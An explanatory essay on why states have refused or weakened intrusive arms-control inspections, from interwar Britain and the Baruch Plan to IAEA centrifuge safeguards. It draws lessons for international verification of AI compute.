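# Why states refuse intrusive arms inspections, and the lessons for verifying AI compute

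## What an inspection regime asks of a state, and how states refuse

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep their agreements to limit or ban weapons. Some of this is done from a distance, by satellite or seismometer, without the observed state's consent. The rest is intrusive inspection, in which outsiders visit a state with its consent to examine its sites, records, staff or equipment. Since the 1920s governments have regularly called for such inspections, but they have also refused, weakened or abandoned them, often after saying publicly that they wanted them. Governments may soon face the same choice over AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models, because several groups of researchers now propose that inspectors count and monitor those chips.

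### From rule to response

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. The wording of the rule being checked determines much of what verification involves. A complete ban is almost always easier to check than a limit, because under a ban a single forbidden item is a violation and nobody has to count. That helped persuade American and Soviet negotiators to ban a whole class of missiles in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, rather than just limit their number.

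The parties then make declarations, which are formal lists of the sites, materials or activities that the treaty covers. A typical declaration gives the location, number, characteristics and status of the weapons. Inspectors use it to decide where to begin, so a state can cheat by leaving something off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the agency's early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

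Monitoring comes next, followed by a judgement on whether a state has broken the rules. A panel of sixteen government experts, including American, Russian and Chinese officials, agreed in *Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008) that the states parties, rather than the inspectors, bear the ultimate responsibility for that judgement. The final step is a response, which can range from a request for clarification to action by the UN Security Council. UNIDIR's proposed test is whether the system has a reasonable chance, not a certainty, of catching a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to act.

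### Four kinds of monitoring

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. A state can use them without the permission of the state being monitored, and the first American-Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arms relied on them almost entirely. The later START I treaty of 1991 made satellite monitoring easier by requiring each side, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos so that the other could count what was inside.

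A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site, and it implies no accusation. For example, IAEA inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants to measure the nuclear material and compare it with the operator's records.

In a challenge inspection, one state requests a short-notice inspection of a site in another, whether or not the site has been declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives every party the right to make such a request. UNIDIR calls this the most contentious type of inspection, because the request itself implies that a violation may have occurred.

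Continuous monitoring keeps people or instruments in place permanently. Under the INF Treaty, each side stationed staff and equipment at one of the other's missile production plants. The treaty also allowed inspectors to X-ray missile canisters at a resolution that showed the type of missile inside but hid the details of its design.

Some systems do not fit neatly into any of these categories. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests has about 300 sensor stations, by Baker's count. It runs continuously and many countries have agreed to host parts of it, but it does not require inspectors to enter laboratories.

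### What the host gives up

Satellites can monitor a state without its help, but inspectors need a great deal from it. The host must let them in with their equipment, give them diplomatic privileges, help with transport and lodging, and take its own officials and plant staff away from other work to escort them. It must also accept that they will pick up collateral information, which is anything they learn beyond whether the host is keeping the rule. Inspectors who come to a military base to look at one weapon may see several others. At a chemical factory they will normally see only lawful production, but the owner's competitors would like to know about that.

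To limit exposure, treaties commonly let a host object to individual inspectors and restrict the instruments they bring. Many also provide for managed access, under which the host may shroud equipment, limit routes or offer other evidence. According to UNIDIR, treaties rarely allow true "anytime, anywhere" inspection, and probably should not. Even with these protections, access good enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that an adversary can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Access is also usually reciprocal, so a government that demands full access abroad must be ready to grant it at home.

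States have accepted very different levels of verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored highest, at 58.69. Its successor, New START, scored 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, scored only 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the politics of each negotiation. They built the score during a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and chose the weights themselves, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Still, so wide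 a gap between the nuclear treaties and the biological one is hard to explain by any choice of weights, and it fits the view that the strength of inspections depends on what governments are willing to host.

### Five ways to refuse

The most direct way for a state to refuse inspections is to reject the treaty that would require them. On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The protocol would have added declarations and visits to the convention, and negotiations had lasted six and a half years. Mahley was unusually frank about the reasons in his speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

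More commonly, a state keeps negotiating and weakens the inspections until it finds them acceptable. It may seek a shorter list of sites, longer notice or a broader right for the host to cover items from view. A state can also win such concessions and still reject the agreement. Mahley acknowledged that the draft he was rejecting already contained a number of elements that the United States had demanded to protect its defences against biological weapons.

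A government can also join a treaty and then exempt itself through national law. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Such an exemption can weaken the inspection regime even if no one invokes it, because other governments know it exists and can write similar ones.

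Challenge inspections deter cheating only if potential cheats believe that some state will request one, and UNIDIR reported in 2003 that states had seldom used their right to do so. Its handbook treats these inspections as a last resort, so states may have seen no case serious enough to justify one. Alternatively, every government may prefer to avoid the political consequences of asking and the risk of a request in return. Outside observers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

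Finally, a state can suspend its part in a regime or leave it. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in 2023. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that, by then, states had already suspended their participation in or left the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty (which allowed unarmed observation flights) and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. A state may prefer suspension to withdrawal because it stops access but can leave the treaty and its limits formally in place.

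The five forms of refusal leave uneven records. A rejection usually comes with a speech and a withdrawal with a list of grievances, but disuse comes with no public explanation. Historians therefore know best the objections that governments chose to announce, which is a reason for some caution about taking them at face value.

### What states object to

Seven objections turn up again and again, in different combinations:

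- *Loss of proprietary information*: inspectors may learn commercially valuable secrets, such as production methods, capacity and costs, and these may reach competitors.
- *Exposure of military strength or weakness*: access may show a rival how good, or how poor, the host's forces and defences are.
- *Spying or targeting by the inspecting side*: inspection teams may include intelligence officers who recruit sources, help to organise a coup or gather coordinates for a later attack.
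- *Futility*: a determined cheat would get past the inspectors anyway.
- *False accusation*: a rival may turn an inspection, or the host's efforts to protect its secrets during one, into an unfounded charge.
- *Unequal burden*: visits will fall mainly on the countries with the most sites to visit, however unlikely those countries are to cheat.
- *Conflict with domestic law*: the constitution, existing statutes or the need for a legislature's consent may rule out the access that the treaty requires.

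Mahley raised all of these except spying and targeting in a single speech. Two of his objections can both hold even though one says inspectors would see too little to recognise a weapons programme and the other says they would see enough to carry off trade secrets. Inspectors could learn secrets from an honest company's real production line and still miss forbidden work that a dishonest government does in a building that is not on the list. Whether both objections hold for a given treaty depends on the technology and on what exactly the inspectors may look at.

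### Telling the stated reason from the real one

Governments have some reasons for refusing inspections that they cannot safely state in public. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that it feared inspectors would discover weaknesses in its forces. Announcing that fear would have revealed that the weaknesses existed, so any public argument against inspection had to rest on other grounds.

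Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how outsiders can misread a state's motive for refusing inspections. Iraqi officials obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections because, Coe and Vaynman argue, Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use whatever the inspectors learned in its efforts to overthrow him. They argue that Iraq had no weapons to conceal, though the obstruction naturally suggested that it did.

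Three sorts of evidence can help separate a state's real objections from its stated ones. Internal records are the best, because they preserve what officials told each other when they were not addressing the other side. Coe and Vaynman draw on them for the Cold War negotiations. But archives open slowly and selectively, and officials also say things for effect to their colleagues.

Trial inspections are quicker. A host lets a practice team into a real plant and learns what the team could infer from what it saw. This directly tests the claim that visitors would pick up trade secrets, and UNIDIR recommends it to reassure industry. The handbook also reports that the chemical industry's initial fears did not come true once inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had begun. A trial is a much weaker test of the spying risk, because a friendly team has no reason to behave as a hostile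 one might.

The third is the state's later conduct. If negotiators resolve an objection and the state promptly raises another, the first was probably not decisive. A state may also come to accept what it once called intolerable. Washington and Moscow began with treaties that satellites could verify, and ended up, as Baker notes, telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and letting inspectors into them. Their earlier refusals may still have been sincere, since both their relations and the available verification methods had changed. But their later openness counts against any claim that such information is too sensitive for states ever to share.

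### Why anyone wants to inspect AI compute

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a computation whose size they often measure in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. They produce a set of numbers, the model weights, which can be copied like any file. Interest in verification has therefore centred on the hardware. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains, data and algorithms spread easily, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted, located and withheld. Leading developers also need ever more chips, because the computing power behind frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The argument for checking how people use these chips is familiar from arms control. Baker,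 Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reason that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worry that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

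The proposals already look much like older inspection regimes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would require states to accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters of chips are running. Governments are far from accepting such inspections. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to Udinmwen (2026), in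 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how that will work. The two governments still have no agreed way to check on each other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whose team includes Chinese and Western researchers, expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more testing and talks with officials and companies.

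## Refusals from the 1920s to the 1963 test ban

### Britain between the wars

After the First World War, the Allies could inspect Germany because they had beaten it. Under the Treaty of Versailles, their officers supervised disarmament inside Germany, which included telling civil aircraft from military ones. British and French officials both concluded that this supervision worked, judging by the government papers Coe and Vaynman quote. As the inspectors withdrew in the 1920s, British officials worried that they would lose sight of what Germany was doing. So when the great powers discussed limits on everyone's forces, they had good evidence that inspection could work, but a general limit meant that the victors would have to admit inspectors too.

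The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspaper reporters could follow its progress. In 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, told the Cabinet that inspection to check the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". Spies might miss a ship slightly over its tonnage limit, but the Admiralty expected them to notice any large excess. The treaties limited competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

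Armies and air forces were harder to watch because so much of their strength was dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. Conscription gave France a supply of trained mechanics whom it could move from civilian trades into the air force in an emergency. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Photographs might show how many warplanes a country had, but not its reserves or how fast its factories could build more. Coe and Vaynman raise in a footnote the possibility of banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which in principle would have removed the need to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. They point out the obvious cost to the civilian economy.

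The remaining option was inspectors, which France insisted on for any limit on land or air forces and Britain refused. The Admiralty explained why in its 1932 paper. British stocks of war material had in some respects "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. When a Cabinet committee discussed inspection in June 1933, the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The committee was particularly worried about France, which Britain had publicly promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend against a German attack. According to the committee's minutes, permanent inspection would tend to show the French that this promise was "of no use at all".

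An admiral who reports shortages to the Cabinet may also be asking for money, so "dangerously low" may be an exaggeration. Coe and Vaynman also chose these passages to support a theory. But the passages come from private papers, and the fear was well founded, since inspectors would probably have found the shortages. The problem with the objection is that it protected a bluff, hiding the shortages from the country that relied on the British guarantee.

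American officials were also wary of on-site inspection, fearing it would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines, then an American possession. Some historians have suggested instead that the powers limited ships and little else because they wanted to restrict offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal papers they read. Each state tended to describe the weapons it most relied on as defensive.

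### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members and asked it to propose ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. They started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. In its covering letter, which appears in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the committee preferred an international agency with "affirmative powers" of its own to one with "merely police-like powers" over national programmes. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, kept most of it and added penalties that no country could veto.

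*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Atomic Archive's text of Baruch's speech of 14 June, describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage every plant producing fissionable material in dangerous quantities and own the material they produced. Only the Authority could carry out research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could run research reactors and carry out other safer activities, but only with its licence and subject to its inspection. Its staff would continuously survey the world's uranium and thorium and would have the right to come and go.

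This arrangement would have made the inspectors' job much easier. Under Baruch's plan, any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so finding one would be "an unambiguous danger signal", whereas inspectors under an ordinary system would have to work out what a national plant was really for.

For the Soviet Union, the Baruch Plan would have meant foreign surveyors looking for ore across its territory, foreign managers in its most important new industry, and punishment it could not veto in the Security Council. The sequence also favoured the Americans, who would stop making bombs and dispose of their existing ones only once the whole system was working. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, told colleagues in private that the plan's stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped.

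Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a convention banning nuclear weapons first and measures to ensure compliance second. He refused any change to the veto. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that, at a closed committee meeting in late July, he called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and argued that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control.

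Soviet archives show that this public position bothered some of his own side. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria on 12 October that the Soviet case was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that on 7 November Molotov told Stalin the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of general arms reductions should be separate from atomic inspection, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

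This was probably not a real change of mind. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and nothing in the cables suggests that he meant to stop it. The new proposal also placed the inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides privately that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes this as one of the few recorded private exchanges of the talks. Forty years later Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own and understood that Truman would not give up his either. If Gromyko was right, no inspection scheme could have saved the plan.

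American officials were less certain about inspection than their public position suggested. In June 1946 the ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, urged Washington to regain the moral high ground. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called inspection the basic issue and said the United States should offer to discuss controls on all weapons if every country accepted "unhampered inspection of military establishments and means of production". He argued that a Soviet refusal would show the world what Soviet claims were worth, but he recommended the offer only if Washington could make it sincerely. The next day, Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, passed on the doubts of another State Department office, including the view that the United States itself "may not desire" inspection of that kind.

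On 22 August Baruch's team met senior officers in New York. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), John Hancock of the delegation said it had no intention of compromising on the plan's basic principles. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no firm commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. He was willing to open all American industrial plants if other countries did the same, and saw the exposure of trade secrets as the chief difficulty. Groves thought it would not be hard to hide any of the processes used at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched uranium, inside one of the larger American factories, so inspectors might miss them.

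Groves also wanted the talks to show the world that Russia had had every chance to accept. If it still refused, he argued, American scientists and foreign opinion would support whatever the United States did next. Groves, who was at the centre of the talks, therefore saw value in a Soviet refusal, but this does not make the offer a sham. Another delegate, Ferdinand Eberstadt, worried that even discussing a fallback would make people suspect the first plan was "obviously unacceptable" by design. Nobody ever found out whether Congress and American companies would have let the inspectors in.

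On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption. Moscow said it objected because the plan did not ban the bomb. Its complaint about the order of events was fair, since the United States would have kept its weapons for years while other countries gave up the means to build any. The Americans also had a fair reply. They were demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and a ban without controls would have left them with neither the bomb nor any way to know whether Stalin had one.

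### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to photograph their territory from the air. Neither would have to give up any weapons. The plan was meant to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen, and so to make both sides less afraid of one.

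The Soviet government rejected Eisenhower's proposed flights as spying. The flights were indeed meant to gather military information, but Eisenhower argued that both sides would be safer if each had this information about the other. The more important issue is which side would have learned more.

A secret CIA estimate of 1951 had already considered what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count and verify each other's forces. It concluded that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research, because it knew little about American work. The United States would gain more on collateral information, such as the state of the economy, the quality of weapons and the standard of training, because Soviet society was so closed. The CIA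 recommended keeping technical data out of the inspectors' reach.

Aerial photography suited American interests very well. It would have recorded airfields, railways and factories across a country where few foreigners could travel freely, while revealing little about how a bomb worked. Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about the United States from its newspapers, maps and public hearings, so although the offer was reciprocal on paper, the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrecy.

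The Soviet Union was also weaker than many Americans realised, and had reason to hide it. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that it was ahead in long-range bombers and then in missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them with boasts about rocket production. Eisenhower sent U-2 spy planes over the country without permission from 1956, and the first successful American photographic satellite followed in 1960. With the photographs, American intelligence in September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at between 10 and 25, far below its earlier forecasts. Open Skies flights would have shown sooner that Khrushchev was bluffing.

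The evidence on whether Moscow refused for that reason is indirect, because internal Soviet discussions are much harder to obtain than American ones. Coe and Vaynman found a top-secret paper written for the American arms control agency in 1963. It judged that the main Soviet worry about inspection was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and improve American chances of destroying Soviet weapons in a first strike. That fear is closely related to the British one, because a country with a handful of missiles depends on the enemy not knowing how few there are or where to find them. The paper also identified a second objection, that Soviet leaders would not tolerate an authority on their soil that they did not control.

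Other Soviet decisions suggest that ideology alone did not explain the refusal. In 1959 Moscow accepted on-site inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, where it had no important military secrets to lose. That same year it told the UN General Assembly that opening military sites to foreigners conflicted with the fear that, until disarmament was complete, they would use what they saw against the host. It proposed that inspection increase in step with disarmament. Western governments could reasonably answer that they needed to see what a country had before they could trust its reductions, but the Soviet concern was also serious, because a state that opens up first takes its largest risk while its rivals are still fully armed. The idea of mutual overflights went unused until negotiators revived it for a 1992 treaty.

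### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Tests in the air, under water or in space could usually be detected from a distance, but underground tests were harder to identify because earthquakes also send waves through the earth. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake rock slips along a fault. A strong, clear recording can show the difference, but a weak signal picked up far away may not. A state that wanted to cheat could also try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

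The Americans and British therefore wanted inspectors to visit the places where instruments had detected ambiguous events. Soviet negotiators accepted that extra information might be useful but argued that visits should be voluntary. They said compulsory visits would collect information unrelated to verification, "in short, espionage".

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to some compulsory visits and were arguing about how many. Washington had once asked for twenty a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. Khrushchev offered two or three, partly, he said, to help Kennedy win the Senate's consent. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three, and he may well have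 felt that the Americans had gone back on their word.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither figure came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The difference still mattered. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous events in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Three visits would have given them about a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven about 42 per cent. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first and done better. Even so, seven visits would not have brought certainty, and three would still have made a programme of several tests risky.

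The two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number of visits, so a compromise on five would not have settled everything. American opponents of a ban emphasised decoupling. The technique could work, but how well depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging a huge cavity in secret and any other traces the work left. Instruments could not settle how much risk of evasion was acceptable. Drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, Daley argues that opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and what a state would lose if caught.

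The Soviet objection that inspections would enable spying seems weaker here than in 1955. Inspectors would have visited particular places a few times a year rather than photographing the whole country, and the Soviet government had already accepted some exposure by offering three visits. It might still reasonably have feared that the other side would choose which events to inspect based on what lay nearby. Rules on routes, escorts and equipment could have reduced that risk, which is presumably one reason the two sides disputed procedures as well as the number of inspections.

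In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, for which they had failed to agree on inspections.

### What could be checked from outside

Fear of revealing strengths played a part in these refusals, with Americans worried about trade secrets in 1946 and atomic research in 1951. But the British papers show a fear of revealing weakness, and later evidence on Soviet missiles makes a similar fear plausible in Moscow. A rival that refuses inspectors may therefore have less than it claims, and a government that assumes the worst may build up its forces against a threat that does not exist.

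When governments could not agree to admit each other's inspectors, they sometimes saved part of an agreement by dropping the terms that required entry. They did this in the naval treaties and the 1963 test ban. Coe and Vaynman, who built a formal model of the problem, find the same pattern in two later negotiations. Talks in 1964 on freezing American and Soviet nuclear forces failed, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos.

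Such agreements were still worth having. The 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet testing in the atmosphere, and most of the fallout. But states continued the activities these agreements left out. The naval powers spent less on battleships but kept arming in other ways, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years after 1963.

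## Nuclear inspectors in commercial plants, 1967 to 2004

Five years after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on admitting each other's inspectors, they asked most other countries to open all their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and did not require them to accept any inspections. Every other party had to renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that it was not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

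### What industry feared

West Germany and Japan had growing nuclear industries and hoped to compete with American companies, which would not face inspections under the treaty. A declassified American document in the National Security Archive records West German fears that inspectors from Communist countries might use their visits for industrial espionage, and that the Soviet Union might use the treaty to hold back West German research. The first fear was reasonable, since the IAEA recruited from its member states, which included the Soviet Union. But nobody had yet inspected a plant under the treaty, so nobody knew how much an inspector would learn.

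Washington took the complaints seriously enough to work some West German suggestions into the draft by April 1967, as *The President’s Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967, Background Paper* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1967) shows. But the worry about industrial espionage persisted. In an Australian diplomatic cable, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a German official contradicts a colleague who had called it a dead issue.

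In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear activities too, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer. The inspections would reveal almost nothing about weapons, because both countries openly made bombs in separate military plants. The offers were meant to place some of the same inspection burden on American and British companies as on their competitors.

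The burden was still unequal. The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980, and it lets the agency choose which plants to inspect from a list of eligible ones. Inspection was therefore only possible for an American company but certain for a West German one.

### The standard agreement

The NPT left the details of inspection to agreements between each state and the IAEA. In April 1970 the agency's board set up a committee to write a model agreement. Ungerer (1971), the West German representative to the agency, recalled in *Safeguards* that several states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they were satisfied with the inspection terms. This gave them considerable influence over the text, which took 82 sessions to finish.

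Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, said industry wanted inspectors to rely heavily on each country's own accounts of its nuclear material and check them statistically. Inspectors should treat a plant as a set of blocks and measure what passed between them, without examining the proprietary information inside each block. Imai thought the aim was to deter diversion by making it risky, which did not require catching anyone in the act.

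The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the most important method, with seals and surveillance in support. It works much like a stock check in a warehouse:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock*

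Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 500. Its books should show 900. If inspectors measure 897, they must decide whether measurement error could explain the missing three kilograms. They can do this without knowing how the plant's machines work.

Routine inspectors check plants at "strategic points", which the state and the agency agree on in advance after examining the plant's design. Paragraph 116 defines these as places that together give inspectors all the information they need under normal conditions. Several other paragraphs also protect the state, but each makes the inspectors' work harder in some way.

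| Paragraph | Protection for the host | Cost to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agency must protect commercial secrets and may not pass what it learns to other states | Outside experts cannot readily check its findings |
| 8 | The agency asks for the minimum information, and sensitive drawings can stay on the host's premises | Analysts cannot study those drawings at headquarters |
| 9 | The host must consent to each inspector | The agency cannot freely choose its staff |
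| 46(b)(iv) | The host can request a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step | Inspectors measure what enters and leaves, but may not see the process |
| 76(c) | Routine inspectors have access only to strategic points and records | They cannot wander through the rest of the site |
| 78–80 | Routine inspections have a ceiling, with an allowance of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor | A suspicious agency cannot simply keep adding routine visits |
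| 73 and 77 | Special inspections elsewhere require consultation and the host's agreement | The host has warning and a chance to object |

The negotiators restricted inspectors' access to individual plants but greatly widened the system's coverage. Earlier agreements had usually covered particular plants or shipments, while INFCIRC/153 covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, apart from mining and ore processing. Ungerer thought industry's fears had largely gone, though he wanted to see how the agency behaved in practice.

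A state's nuclear material accounts can balance while it makes bomb material in a building it has never reported. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its safeguards agreement was in force, and the programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later acknowledged that Iraq and North Korea had shown it must also look for undeclared material and activities.

The agreement's text only partly explains the failure. Paragraph 2 required the agency to cover all the nuclear material in a country, and the agency's board could demand urgent action if a state refused a special inspection. But inspectors spent their time at agreed points in declared plants, so the agency was unlikely to find evidence that would justify a special inspection. In 1997 the board approved a model additional protocol, which states could choose to accept. It gave inspectors wider access and more information,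 and let host states use managed access.

### Inside the centrifuge hall

INFCIRC/153 worked less well for plants that enrich uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs need. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed and slightly separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Operators connect many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage raises the proportion further. Fuel for power stations is usually 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched, and bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent.

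A plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators connect the cascades in series, so that each feeds the next. They might also bring in unreported uranium and secretly remove the product. Inspectors who only weighed material at the edge of the plant would miss both, provided the reported material still balanced. To rule out cheating, they had to look inside the cascade hall, which also contained the machines whose design the owners most wanted to hide.

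In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA inspector says that the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused inspectors' request to enter its centrifuge hall. They could work outside the hall, but from there they could not rule out diversion or higher enrichment. Imai had warned in 1971 that delegates sometimes disagreed about what they had just accepted, and that much would depend on later arrangements for individual plants. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disputes over access and other basic questions delayed a safeguards model for centrifuge plants for more than a decade.

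The countries that owned the centrifuge technology resolved the impasse through a technical negotiation. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that six of them set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. The six were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands).

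The participants first agreed to work on practical measures without settling the legal dispute over whether NPT inspectors should look for undeclared activities at all. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States on this. If the participants had insisted on resolving it, they might never have discussed who could enter which room.

Technical teams then compared inspection strategies that allowed different degrees of access to the cascades. The United States contributed a worked example for its planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Menzel reports that after two and a half years the project chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" for commercial plants. Inspectors would enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times a year, and would do the rest of their work outside the halls. All six governments committed to this approach for their existing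 and future centrifuge plants.

Walker found in government documents that the three Urenco partners struggled to form a common position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo on their own. The technical work had given the governments workable options, but they still had to decide how much exposure to accept. A Belfer Center summary of Walker's research concludes that political compromise did much to resolve the question of cascade access.

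*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes the routine that developed for these visits. The IAEA typically visits each plant 4 to 14 times a year. It notifies the national authorities and asks to enter the hall within two hours. That gives the operator time to put away sensitive items, but probably not enough to undo a major change to the pipes.

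Once inside, the inspectors look for unreported equipment for adding or removing uranium, and for cascades connected in series. They compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the agency and the state. They also measure radiation from the main pipes to check whether highly enriched uranium is flowing through them. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* explains that the Hexapartite project recommended a "go/no-go" test for this purpose. The test gives only a yes or no result, so the inspectors need not learn the exact enrichment.

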